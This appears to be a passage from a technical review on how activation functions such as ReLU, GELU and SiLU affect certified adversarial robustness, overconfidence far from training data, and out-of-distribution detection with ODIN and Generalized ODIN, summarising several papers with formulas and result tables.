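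*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that deciding with certainty whether a ReLU network is robust at a given input is an NP-complete problem, which no known method solves efficiently in every case. A limit on curvature avoids this difficulty in some cases.

In *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, Singla and Feizi (2020) start from the difference f between the scores of the correct class and a rival class. An attacker wants to make f as small as possible without moving far from the original input. This is hard because f can have many low points, and a search may stop at the wrong one. They add a penalty to f, equal to η/2 times the squared distance from the original input. If the curvature of f never falls below −4, for example, any η above 4 makes the sum bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point that a standard search can find.

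No penalty of this kind can remove a downward corner. Two ReLU units can produce such a corner, since −ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = −|x|. Adding (η/2)x² gives a function with two minima, at x = 1/η and x = −1/η, however large η is. The curvature must therefore be bounded, and ReLU's is not bounded at its corner.

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi had earlier used a similar penalty to prove a bound on a model's average loss when the data distribution shifts by a limited amount. Xie and colleagues cite this as theoretical evidence that replacing ReLU with a smooth function can make such a bound tractable.

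A search for the nearest adversarial example uses the same approach. When its solution lies on the decision boundary, Singla and Feizi can prove that no closer adversarial example exists. On MNIST with sigmoid networks, they found the closest adversarial example for only 2.24% of test images when the network had two layers and 0.01% when it had four. After they added a penalty on curvature during training, the shares rose to 44.17% and 19.53%. All these networks used sigmoid, which is smooth, so smoothness alone helped little without low curvature in the whole network.

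The certificates followed the same pattern. Three- and four-layer sigmoid networks had a certified robust accuracy of 0% after ordinary training. A mild curvature penalty raised this to 88.33% and 89.61%, respectively, and lowered accuracy on unaltered images by at most one percentage point. Singla and Feizi calculate an upper bound on the curvature by combining the slopes and weights of successive layers, so the bound becomes looser as networks get deeper.

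They also compared their full method with CROWN-IBP, an existing method that tracks how far each layer's values can move and works with both ReLU and softplus. The table gives certified robust accuracy on MNIST at a radius of 1.58.

| Layers | Curvature method, softplus (%) | CROWN-IBP, softplus (%) | CROWN-IBP, ReLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69.79 | 42.36 | 44.96 |
| 3 | 57.78 | 42.14 | 44.74 |
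| 4 | 53.19 | 41.34 | 43.83 |

With CROWN-IBP, softplus did about 2.5 points worse than ReLU at every depth. The large advantage in the first column therefore comes from the curvature method, which softplus makes possible, and does not show that softplus networks are more robust in general. The advantage also shrinks as layers are added, and the networks tested were small and fully connected. Singla and Feizi also derived a certificate for two-layer ReLU networks by finding a curved function that always stays below the score difference, so this kind of proof does not strictly require a smooth activation.

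### Proofs that rely on a small Lipschitz constant

Another kind of certificate uses the network's Lipschitz constant L. The margin is the difference between the highest class score and the second highest. If the margin is large and the scores can change only slowly, a small perturbation cannot reverse their order. Brau and colleagues give the guaranteed radius as

radius = margin / (√2 · L)

A large margin alone does not guarantee robustness. In the paper's example, an ordinary ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2 on a CIFAR-10 image, but the margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. The plot for a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 shows a certified distance of about 0.24, which requires a margin of only about 0.34.

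The activation function affects this guarantee through its steepest slope. With the same weights, ten layers of GELU make the bound on L about 3.4 times as large as with ReLU, and the constant that Luo and colleagues derived for SiLU makes it about 2.6 times as large. A margin that certifies a radius of 0.24 with ReLU would certify about 0.09 with SiLU and 0.07 with GELU.

Because this bound is often loose, a smaller certificate does not show that a GELU network is easier to attack.

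Dividing each function by its steepest slope would remove this penalty. But the slope for large positive inputs would then be about 0.91 for SiLU and 0.89 for GELU. After ten layers, differences between such inputs would shrink to about 39% of their original size with SiLU and 30% with GELU, and the margins could shrink too.

The ideal activation function for this purpose has a slope of 1 or −1 everywhere, so that it neither amplifies nor weakens a change. ReLU does not meet this condition because its slope is 0 for negative inputs. A smooth function of a single input can meet it only if it is a straight line, because its slope cannot jump between 1 and −1. But a network needs nonlinear functions, so a corner, where the slope changes abruptly, is useful here.

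Anil, Lucas and Grosse addressed the problem in 2019 with GroupSort, which Brau and colleagues describe in their tutorial. It divides a layer's values into small groups and sorts each group. With groups of two, GroupSort is called MinMax, and it turns the values −1.2 and 0.3 into 0.3 and −1.2. Sorting only rearranges the values, so it preserves the length of the vector they form and does not weaken gradients. Anil and colleagues proved that suitably constrained GroupSort networks can approximate any function with a given Lipschitz constant, but their proof does not use the Euclidean distance that these certificates use.

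ReLU can also work in such networks if a residual connection adds the layer's input to its output. The combination x − 2 · ReLU(x) equals −|x|, whose slope is 1 or −1 except at zero. Replacing ReLU with GELU would allow slopes as steep as 1.26. Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 proof that residual ReLU networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can approximate any single-output function with the same constant.

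The strongest certified results of early 2026 come from networks whose activation function has a sharper corner than ReLU. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) takes the absolute value of three quarters of each layer's channels and leaves the rest unchanged. The derivative of the absolute value jumps by 2 at zero, twice as much as ReLU's. When half the channels use the absolute value, this activation is equivalent to MinMax up to a rotation of the values before and after it.

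On ImageNet, their largest model, with two billion parameters, reached a certified robust accuracy of 41.2% at a radius of 36/255, or about 0.14. BRONet, a leading model from 2025, reached 40.7% using additional generated images. At a radius of 1, the new model reached 22.4%, compared with 14.2% for an earlier model.

These radii are far smaller than the attacks in the ImageNet training experiments. Changing every pixel value of a 224-by-224 colour image by 4 out of 255 produces a perturbation with a Euclidean length of about 6.1. The certified and measured robust accuracies on ImageNet are therefore not comparable here.

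Hu and colleagues also compared activation functions on CIFAR-10. Certified accuracy varied little, from 72.5% to 73.2%, across MinMax and three versions of their own function. They did not test a smooth function, so the experiment doesn't show how much accuracy would be lost with GELU or SiLU. Brau and colleagues point out a separate obstacle for transformers, which commonly use GELU: standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. They know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

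Software errors can also undermine a certificate. Many programs estimate the spectral norm of a weight matrix iteratively, approaching the true value from below. If they stop too early, they underestimate L and overstate the certified radius. Brau and colleagues describe a check of one published certifier that found exploitable errors. In one case, the certifier certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that distance.

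### Proofs that work with any activation function

Randomized smoothing avoids the question of slopes. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy with an ordinary network and returns the class with the most votes. If that class receives a share p₁ of the votes and the runner-up receives p₂, the certified radius is

radius = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ. With σ = 0.5 and shares of 90% and 10%, the radius is about 0.64. The formula contains nothing about the network's internal functions, so the proof works equally well with ReLU, GELU or even k-winners-take-all.

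Randomized smoothing produces a smooth classifier by averaging over noise, just as noise on an analog chip gives a ReLU unit a smooth average output. Singla and Feizi prove that it also limits the classifier's curvature. According to Hu and colleagues, the method needs thousands to tens of thousands of passes through the network per image. The guarantee is also probabilistic, with a chance, typically below 0.1%, that a certificate is wrong.

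The activation function could still matter indirectly, because a network that classifies noisy images more accurately tends to give the correct class a larger share of the votes. Changing the shares in the example from 90% and 10% to 92% and 8% would increase the radius from 0.64 to 0.70.

In Hendrycks and Gimpel's random-noise test, GELU did at least as well as ReLU, which is weak evidence for such a benefit. But ReLU, SiLU and GELU had nearly equal results in *Geometric Monomial (GEM)*, so a large benefit is unlikely.

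## Confidence far from the training data

An OOD detector that relies on confidence works only if the network's confidence is lower far from the training data than near it. But Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that scaling up almost any input far enough brings a ReLU network's confidence in one class arbitrarily close to 100%.

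Their proof uses the straight pieces of ReLU, but smooth activation functions such as GELU, SiLU and softplus have the same problem because they grow in the same way as ReLU for large inputs.

### Why ReLU networks become certain

A ReLU unit is linear as long as it stays on or stays off. For each combination of on and off units, the network therefore computes a single affine function (a linear map plus a constant) on one region of the input space. A network has finitely many units, so it has finitely many regions. Each region is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points.

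Now multiply an input x by a growing factor α, so that it moves outward along a ray. Because the regions are convex, the ray can never return to a region it has left. It must therefore eventually enter a region that it never leaves. In that region the logits are

f(αx) = αVx + a

where the matrix V and the vector a are fixed. If vₖ is the row of V for class k, the gap between the logits of classes k and j is

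α(vₖ − vⱼ) · x + aₖ − aⱼ

Let k be the class with the largest value of vₖ · x. Its lead over every other class eventually grows in proportion to α, so its softmax probability approaches 1.

Suppose, for example, that a network has a single input x, that the training data lie between 0 and 2, and that the logit of class B is always 0. The logit of class A is

ReLU(x) − 0.8 · ReLU(x − 2) − 1

At x = 2 this logit is 1, so the network gives class A a probability of 73%. Beyond x = 2 the slope drops from 1 to 0.2, but the logit keeps rising. The probability is 93% at x = 10 and more than 99.99% at x = 50, although the training set has no data there.

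The theorem's only condition is that no two rows of V are identical in any region. Changing 0.8 to 1 in the example would violate it. Both logits would then be flat beyond 2, and the probability of class A would stay at 73%. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally trained network violating the condition unless its output is constant. Forcing a network to violate it in every outer region would prevent the problem, but they know of no way to do this.

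The theorem also covers LeakyReLU, convolutions, residual connections and pooling. Hein and colleagues point out that dividing the logits by a fixed temperature, as the detector ODIN does, cannot help because the gaps between them still grow.

### Extending the theorem to smooth activations

A GELU network has no linear regions, so the proof does not apply to it directly. The following extension follows from the theorem but is not in the paper. It relies on each smooth function staying within a fixed distance d of ReLU. This distance is at most 0.69 for softplus, 0.28 for SiLU and 0.17 for GELU.

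Take any trained GELU network and build a copy that has the same weights but uses ReLU. Give both networks the same input. After the first hidden layer, matching units differ by at most d. Suppose the absolute values of the weights entering any one unit add up to at most M. The inputs to the next layer then differ by at most Md. ReLU never enlarges a difference, and exchanging the functions adds at most d, so the outputs of that layer differ by at most Md + d. After L hidden layers, the logits of the two networks differ by at most

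C = d · (M + M² + … + Mᴸ)

For GELU with M = 3 and three hidden layers, C is about 6.6, so the gap between two logits differs by at most 13.3 between the GELU network and its ReLU copy. C can be very large in a deep network, but it does not depend on the input, so this difference stays bounded along the ray. The gap in the ReLU copy grows without limit, so the gap in the GELU network must too, and the GELU network's confidence tends to 1. The distinct-rows condition must still hold, but for the ReLU copy.

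Measurements on small networks are consistent with this. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, warn that results about ReLU do not automatically carry over to smooth functions. They trained a network with 64 GELU units to compute x² for inputs between −3 and 3. At inputs of 200 and −200 it returned about 1,100 and 1,180, which is roughly linear growth in both directions, even though a single GELU unit is nearly flat on one side. Units with positive input weights dominate at large positive inputs, and units with negative input weights dominate at large negative inputs.

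In another test with several network widths, the outputs of 14 of 15 GELU networks grew in both directions. In the exception, all the input weights were positive, so every unit's output approached zero as the input became more negative, and the network's output approached a constant. A classifier that did this would violate the distinct-rows condition, so such exceptions can occur, at least in networks with a single input.

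### Normalization

The extension assumes a plain feedforward network. Batch normalization does not change the conclusion, because after training it only multiplies and shifts values by fixed numbers. Layer normalization does change it, because it rescales the n values in a layer to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 separately for each input, so the vector always has length √n. If the later layers receive only this vector, the logits cannot exceed a limit set by those layers' weights.

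Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, studied how infinitely wide networks trained for regression extrapolate. Without layer normalization, some training sets lead to unbounded predictions. With one normalization layer anywhere in the network, the average prediction over random initial weights stays bounded for every training set.

They also trained ordinary ReLU networks on data about small proteins and tested them on larger ones. On the larger proteins, the networks explained 31% of the variance without layer normalization and 50% with it. On small proteins, networks with and without it performed almost equally well. Since all these networks used ReLU, the improvement did not require a different activation function.

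Transformers usually combine GELU with layer normalization, so if we compare a transformer with a ReLU ResNet, we could mistake an effect of the normalization for an effect of GELU. Bounded logits do not guarantee low confidence. With two classes, a gap of 10 between the logits gives a confidence above 99.99%.

### Functions that level off or fade

Tanh is smooth, like GELU, but its output is bounded. In *Calibrated and uncertain?*, Grefsrud, Blaser and Buanes (2025) compared bounded and unbounded activations by training classifiers with tanh and with ReLU. They used artificial data with two coordinates and two classes. Most of the training points lay within 30 units of the origin, and the most distant test points lay 700 to 1,000 units away. The four neural methods included ensembles of 20 networks and Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random units and measures how much the predictions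 vary.

With ReLU, the class probability at the distant points was usually close to 1 and the estimated uncertainty close to 0. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that reverts to its prior assumptions where it has no data, gave probabilities near 0.5 with high uncertainty.

With tanh, the probability settled around 0.8. On one dataset, the uncertainty rose clearly with distance from the training data for the two ensemble methods if they had at least 1,000 training points. On the other, it rose only for evidential deep learning, and that method's estimates varied wildly with direction. Grefsrud and colleagues conclude that tanh is not a robust solution.

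The shape of tanh suggests why. Along a ray, each unit in the first layer approaches −1 or 1, so the network's output approaches a constant. That constant depends on the weights and the ray's direction, and ordinary training does not push it towards 0.5.

High confidence far from the training data can be correct. On one of the two datasets, the ReLU networks' predicted probabilities matched the true class frequencies almost perfectly in the sparse outer part of the test data. However, these probabilities did not indicate that training data were scarce there.

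A radial basis function (RBF) network does become unsure. Its units respond to the distance from a training point, and the logit for class k is

fₖ(x) = Σᵢ aₖᵢ · exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²)

Far from every training point xᵢ, all the terms vanish, the logits approach 0, and each of K classes gets a probability close to 1/K. Hein and colleagues proved that every probability is within ε of 1/K once the distance r to the nearest training point satisfies

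r² ≥ (1/γ) · ln( A / ln(1 + Kε) )

where A is the largest total absolute difference between the weights of two classes. With two classes, γ = 1, A = 20 and ε = 0.01, a distance of about 2.6 is enough to keep both probabilities between 49% and 51%.

Meronen, Irwanto and Solin (2020), in *Stationary Activations for Uncertainty Calibration in Deep Learning*, designed activation functions that bring some of this behaviour to ordinary networks. They derived them from the Matérn family, a standard choice of prior for Gaussian processes. Up to a constant factor, the functions are

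σ(x) = x^(ν − 1/2) · e^(−λx) for x > 0, and 0 otherwise

where ν controls the smoothness and λ the rate of decay. The function rises and then fades. With ν = 3/2 and λ = √3, its value at an input of 5 is about 0.4% of its peak.

Meronen and colleagues tested Matérn activation functions on CIFAR-10 by training on five of the ten classes and treating the other five as unfamiliar. They added one layer to a pretrained GoogLeNet and changed the activation function only in that layer. The ReLU version and the Matérn version with ν = 5/2 both reached 97% accuracy on the familiar classes. When uncertainty was measured with Monte Carlo dropout, the Matérn functions separated familiar from unfamiliar images, but ReLU did not. The Matérn functions also improved this separation on simulated radar signals, with nearly the same accuracy as ReLU.

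Lowering ν makes the function less smooth, and it improved the separation on CIFAR-10. By the formula, the version with ν = 3/2 has a corner at zero, like ReLU, so a continuous derivative does not explain the improvement. The paper nevertheless describes every version with ν above 1 as continuously differentiable.

A jump in the output itself made training harder. The version with ν = 1/2, which has such a jump, reached only 49% accuracy on a forest-cover task, while the version with ν = 3/2 reached 96%.

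The evidence for these functions has limits. The CIFAR-10 and radar comparisons rely on histograms rather than a metric such as AUROC. The theoretical link to Gaussian processes holds only for networks with a single, infinitely wide hidden layer. A unit's output also shrinks as its weighted input grows in magnitude, not as distance from the data increases, so the unit can still respond strongly to a distant point if its weighted input is small.

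The table summarizes what happens along a typical ray in a plain network. For the Matérn functions, it assumes one hidden layer.

| Function | Derivative jump at zero | Behaviour for large inputs | Confidence far away |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | yes | grows on one side | tends to 1 |
| Softplus, SiLU, GELU | no | grows on one side | tends to 1 |
| Tanh | no | levels off | a constant that depends on the direction |
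| Matérn, ν = 3/2 | yes | fades to 0 | a constant set by the output biases |
| Matérn, ν = 5/2 | no | fades to 0 | a constant set by the output biases |
| Gaussian (RBF network) | no | fades to 0 | tends to 1/K |

The last column depends on the behaviour for large inputs, not on the jump in the derivative. *Mitigating Overconfidence in Out-of-Distribution Detection by Capturing Extreme Activations* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Cinà, 2024) proves a related result for any activation function. If scaling up an input drives the confidence to 1, at least one penultimate-layer feature must grow without limit. Scaling up an input therefore cannot drive the confidence to 1 when the features are bounded, whether or not the function is smooth.

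### Remedies that keep ReLU

Training a network differently can lower its confidence on unfamiliar inputs without a new activation function. Hein and colleagues filled half of each training batch with noise images and trained the network to give every class the same probability for these images. They made the noise by shuffling the pixels of training images or drawing pixels at random, then blurring the result.

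A stronger version, called ACET (adversarial confidence enhancing training), uses 40 steps of PGD to search near each noise image for an image on which the network is as confident as possible, then trains the network to be unsure on that image. This is adversarial training applied to noise instead of photographs. The table gives the AUROC of maximum softmax probability for ResNets trained on CIFAR-10.

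| Unfamiliar images | Ordinary training (%) | Training on noise (%) | ACET (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 82.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 3.5 | 3.2 | 99.9 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 85.0 | 97.8 | 98.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 85.6 | 85.0 | 85.2 |
| Classrooms (LSUN) | 87.2 | 86.4 | 85.8 |
| ImageNet photographs | 85.8 | 85.3 | 85.9 |

Only ACET withstood the altered noise. Both methods made house numbers much easier to detect, but neither helped noticeably with the other photographs. The error rate on CIFAR-10 stayed about the same. ACET also lowered the average confidence on adversarial examples from 100% to 63%, although its training had not included any.

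ACET does not remove the problem that the theorem describes. Hein and colleagues measured by what factor they had to multiply the pixel values of noise images before the network was 99.9% confident. On CIFAR-10, the median factor was 8 for the ordinary network and 45 for the ACET network. On CIFAR-100, it was about 10 for both.

Ordinary training gives each weight one value. In *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) take a Bayesian approach and average the network's predictions over a normal distribution of plausible weights. Far from the data, small differences between plausible weights lead to large differences between logits, which makes the average less certain.

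They proved that it is enough to do this for the last layer of a two-class network. If φ is the vector of penultimate features, μ the average weight vector and Σ the covariance matrix of the weights, the confidence is approximately

s( |μ · φ| / √(1 + (π/8) · φᵀΣφ) ), with s(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Both the numerator and the square root eventually grow in proportion to φ, so their ratio levels off. Suppose there is one feature, whose weight has mean 1 and variance 1. The confidence is 70% when the feature is 1 and only 83% when it is 1,000. If the weight were fixed at 1, the confidence would rise from 73% to practically 100%.

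In general, the confidence under this approximation cannot exceed

s( ‖μ‖ / √(π/8 · λ) )

where λ is the smallest variance of the weights in any direction. The bound holds for any feature vector, so it applies to GELU networks as well. It can also be too weak to help. In the example, a variance of 0.01 instead of 1 would allow a confidence of 99.99999%. A larger variance lowers the limit but also makes the network less confident on familiar inputs. Kristiadi and colleagues therefore chose the variance using both familiar images and random noise.

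They also tested the method with more than two classes, which their proof does not cover. The table gives AUROC for ordinary networks and for the same networks with the Bayesian last layer. The far-away noise consists of random images with pixel values multiplied by 2,000.

| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | Ordinary (%) | Bayesian last layer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 95.8 | 96.4 |
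| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 91.9 | 92.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Far-away noise | 10.9 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 78.8 | 80.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 81.0 | 82.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | Far-away noise | 2.8 | 99.9 |
| MNIST | Far-away noise | 0.1 | 9.6 |

On the CIFAR datasets, the method almost completely solved the far-away case but improved detection of real photographs by less than two points. On MNIST, a Bayesian treatment of only the last layer was not enough, but extending it to all the layers raised AUROC on the far-away noise to 97.3%.

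### Where the theorem matters in practice

The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, as many measurements can. Ulmer and Cinà proved in 2021 that, under some conditions, scaling up a single input variable is enough to push a ReLU network's confidence towards 100%. A misplaced decimal point in a medical record could scale a variable this way. Azizmalayeri and colleagues simulated such errors by multiplying one variable in intensive-care records by 10, 100 or 1,000. For data about beans and wine, they used factors of only 2 to 4, because overconfidence appeared at smaller factors.

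Adding a penalty for unusually large penultimate-layer features improved the AUROC of maximum softmax probability by an average of 45.6% across five datasets of this kind. Other detectors clip these features instead.

Time is another unbounded input. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) refers to the ReLU theorem and studies predictions for times far beyond a patient's last observation. In its experiments, the predicted probabilities reached their limiting values within a few years after that observation.

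Image pixels, in contrast, have a fixed range. An image with one pixel at full brightness cannot be scaled up and remain valid, so the theorem does not apply directly. Even so, when Hein and colleagues clipped their scaled noise images back to the valid range, the ordinary networks were more than 95% confident on nearly all of them, though standard benchmarks do not contain such images.

Confidence usually falls on real photographs that differ from the training data. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network of Hein and colleagues had an average confidence of 95% on CIFAR-10 and between 74% and 80% on four sets of unfamiliar photographs. Rocha and colleagues describe a similar finding by Kang and colleagues, who studied eight kinds of distribution shift. As images became less like the training data, predictions tended towards the constant answer that minimizes the average training loss. If all classes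 are equally common in the training data, that answer gives each class the same probability.

The two findings are compatible because the theorem describes a limit that photographs do not reach. Ziomek and colleagues suggest that the output of very wide ReLU networks with many input dimensions may stay nearly constant over a large region before it starts to grow. Detection on image benchmarks depends mainly on how much confidence scores in the 74% to 80% range overlap with those for familiar images. The theorem gives no reason to expect GELU to reduce or increase that overlap.

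## ODIN and Generalized ODIN

On image benchmarks, maximum softmax probability often gives familiar and unfamiliar photographs similar scores. ODIN (out-of-distribution detector for neural networks) tries to separate these scores without retraining the network. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, divided the logits by a large constant and shifted each image slightly in the direction that raises its top class's score. The shift depends on the network's gradient, so a smoother activation derivative could plausibly affect ODIN more directly than it affects most other detectors.

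### Temperature scaling

ODIN divides every logit by a temperature T before applying softmax. With N classes, the score of class i is

Sᵢ(x; T) = e^(fᵢ(x)/T) / Σⱼ e^(fⱼ(x)/T)

and the detector uses the largest of these. Training uses T = 1, but ODIN usually works best with T around 1,000. All the scores are then close to 1/N, and only their small differences matter.

A high temperature changes which images score highest. Suppose a network with four classes gives a photograph of a dog the logits 10 for dog, 9 for cat and 0 for car and truck, and gives an unfamiliar image 6, 3, 3 and 3. At T = 1 the unfamiliar image looks more familiar, with a score of 0.87 against 0.73, because the dog photograph's cat logit is close to its dog logit. At T = 1,000 the dog photograph scores higher, with 0.2513 against 0.2506.

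The reason is that at high temperatures the score depends almost entirely on

m(x) = f_top(x) − (1/N) · Σⱼ fⱼ(x)

which is the lead of the top logit over the average logit. The lead is 5.25 for the dog and 2.25 for the unfamiliar image. Liang and colleagues found that familiar images tend to have a larger lead, and that their remaining logits are also more spread out, perhaps because some classes resemble each other and others do not. At low temperatures this spread lowers the scores of familiar images. Above a temperature of about 100, raising it further made little difference.

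### The input step

After choosing the temperature, ODIN changes the image slightly:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log S(x; T))

Here S is the score of the top class and ε is the step size. The formula resembles one step of PGD, but ODIN raises the score of the top class, whereas an attacker lowers the score of the correct class. The detector accepts the image if the new score exceeds a threshold. The classifier still labels the original image, so ODIN does not affect accuracy.

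The step raises the score of almost any image. It helps only if familiar images gain more than unfamiliar ones. For a small step, the new score is approximately

log S(x̃; T) ≈ log S(x; T) + ε · ‖∇ₓ log S(x; T)‖₁

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Images with larger gradients therefore gain more. At high temperatures, the same argument applies to the lead m. If two images both have a lead of 3, but their gradients have 1-norms of 500 and 200, a step of 0.0012 raises the leads to 3.60 and 3.24.

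In the DenseNet that Liang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, familiar images tended to have larger gradients than most unfamiliar ones, even when their scores were equal before the step. The formula does not imply this difference, and a different activation function could make it larger or smaller.

### How the activation function enters

The gradient of the logits is a product of weights and activation slopes. In a network with L hidden layers, it is

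V(x) = W_(L+1) · D_L(x) · W_L · … · D₁(x) · W₁

where each W is a weight matrix and each D is a diagonal matrix with the slopes of one layer's units. With ReLU, every slope is 0 or 1. With GELU, the slopes range from about −0.13 to 1.13 and change gradually with the input.

As long as no ReLU unit switches on or off, V is constant and a step δ changes the logits by exactly Vδ. The first-order argument is then exact for the lead m. A smooth network adds a second-order term because its slopes change during the step. ReLU therefore fits ODIN's argument better than GELU does when the step stays within a region where no unit switches.

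But a step that changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR image will probably switch some units. Suppose the step raises a unit's input from −0.01 to 0.04. Based on the slope at −0.01, the predicted change in a ReLU unit's output is zero, but the output rises by 0.04. For a GELU unit, the predicted rise is 0.0246 and the actual rise is 0.0256. Liang and colleagues found that very large steps made detection worse, and suggested that second-order and higher terms were the likely cause. In a ReLU network at high temperature, these prediction errors come almost entirely from units that switch.

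If smoothness helps ODIN, the input step should improve detection more in a smooth network than in a ReLU network trained the same way. Low curvature should also let ODIN take a longer step before its first-order argument fails. But a more accurate gradient would not be enough by itself, because it could raise the scores of unfamiliar images as much as those of familiar ones.

A direct test could use a single trained ReLU network. Xie and colleagues replaced ReLU's slope with softplus's only in the attacker's gradient, and the same replacement would work for ODIN's perturbation step. The logits, weights and temperature would stay the same, so any change in detection would come from the slope. No published experiment appears to have tried this.

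The closest available evidence is a ResNet-18 comparison in *DAVIS* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026). ODIN outperformed maximum softmax probability by nearly the same margin with ReLU, SiLU, GELU and tanh. That margin combines the effects of the temperature and the input step, so a small change in either effect could go unnoticed.

### The original results

Liang and colleagues tested ODIN on WRN-28-10 and on a 100-layer DenseNet, in which each layer receives the outputs of earlier layers. The standard versions of both architectures use ReLU. The table gives FPR95 in percent for photographs from TinyImageNet (a subset of ImageNet) and LSUN (a collection of scenes), all shrunk to the size of CIFAR images.

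| Network | Trained on | TinyImageNet, softmax | TinyImageNet, ODIN | LSUN, softmax | LSUN, ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | CIFAR-10 | 40.8 | 7.5 | 33.6 | 3.8 |
| WRN-28-10 | CIFAR-10 | 45.6 | 25.5 | 35.0 | 17.6 |
| DenseNet | CIFAR-100 | 82.2 | 44.3 | 83.3 | 44.0 |
| WRN-28-10 | CIFAR-100 | 79.2 | 55.9 | 82.2 | 56.5 |

ODIN improved every result, but by very different amounts. With CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, it lowered FPR95 by 33 points for DenseNet and by 20 points for WRN-28-10. Both networks used the same activation function, so the difference between them is not evidence about smoothness.

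ODIN's gain almost disappeared when the unfamiliar images closely resembled the training data. Liang and colleagues trained networks on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes and used images from the other 20 as the unfamiliar ones. ODIN lowered FPR95 only from 84.1% to 81.1% for DenseNet and from 80.4% to 78.3% for WRN-28-10.

A smoother gradient can improve only ODIN's input step, and it is unclear how much of ODIN's gain comes from that step. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), temperature scaling generally improves the separation more than the input step does. But Liang and colleagues found that the step still helped considerably on most datasets after they had set the temperature to 1,000.

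The ODIN researchers also used OOD images to choose the settings. For each OOD dataset, they set aside 1,000 images and picked the best of 10 temperatures and 21 step sizes between 0 and 0.004. They report that the choice of OOD dataset for this tuning made little difference. Still, people deploying a detector may have no examples of the inputs it needs to reject.

### Generalized ODIN

Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized ODIN*, removed the need for unfamiliar images. They started from the observation that a classifier's probabilities assume that the input belongs to one of the known classes. If d stands for "the input is in-distribution", the rule of conditional probability gives

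p(class | d, x) = p(class, d | x) / p(d | x)

Suppose an unfamiliar image has a 0.1 probability of being in-distribution and a 0.09 probability of being both in-distribution and a cat. An ordinary classifier outputs the quotient, 0.9, so its confidence is high even though both probabilities are low.

Hsu and colleagues therefore built the division into the network. The logit for class i is

fᵢ(x) = hᵢ(x) / g(x)

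where hᵢ measures how well the penultimate features match class i, and g is a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the same features. They hoped that training would make hᵢ behave like the joint probability and g like the probability of being in-distribution. Nothing guarantees this, because the training data contain no unfamiliar images. During detection, the score is usually the largest hᵢ, without the division.

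Generalized ODIN tests three versions of hᵢ: the usual weighted sum, the negative squared distance to a learned class centre, and the cosine of the angle between the features and a class vector. The cosine version was the most reliable. The function g acts like a temperature that depends on the input, and it ends in a sigmoid, which is smooth and bounded. But this sigmoid is in the output layer, and the hidden layers keep their usual activation function, so the method's success is not evidence for or against GELU or SiLU.

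For the input step, Hsu and colleagues choose the ε that gives the highest total score on familiar validation images:

ε* = argmax over ε of Σ S(x̂)

where x̂ is the image after the step. They search only six values, from 0.0025 to 0.08. This rule connects the step size to curvature. If the score rose in a straight line, the largest step would always win. Suppose instead that the average rise is aε − ½bε², where a is the initial slope and b measures how quickly the slope falls. The best step is then a/b. With a = 20 and b = 1,000 it is 0.02, and halving the curvature doubles it to 0.04. A network with lower curvature could therefore use a longer step, but the rule never checks how much the scores of unfamiliar images rise.

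The next table gives FPR95 in percent for DenseNet. The two middle columns compare ODIN tuned on unfamiliar images with ODIN using T = 1,000 and a step size chosen by the new rule. Generalized ODIN is the cosine version, with the step size chosen by the same rule.

| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | Softmax | ODIN, tuned on OOD data | ODIN, no OOD data | Generalized ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
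| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 52.6 | 7.6 | 48.1 | 4.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 43.7 | 3.8 | 40.8 | 2.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers (SVHN) | 59.5 | 13.8 | 51.3 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 77.7 | 57.4 | 40.6 | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 76.3 | 58.8 | 36.0 | 6.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers (SVHN) | 81.1 | 29.4 | 64.7 | 23.0 |

Without OOD data for tuning, ODIN lost most of its advantage on CIFAR-10. Its AUROC was slightly lower than that of maximum softmax probability on five of the eight OOD datasets that Hsu and colleagues used. On CIFAR-100, however, the untuned version beat the tuned one on two of the three datasets in the table. Differences between the trained networks probably also affected these comparisons, because the tuned results come from another paper, which trained its own DenseNets.

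Generalized ODIN was the best method in every row, but it requires training a new network and loses some accuracy on harder tasks. For ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 78.5% to 75.8%, or to 77.2% with extra dropout. The results changed little across DenseNet, ResNet and wide residual networks of different depths, all of which normally use ReLU. A large improvement in detection was therefore possible without a smooth activation function in the hidden layers.

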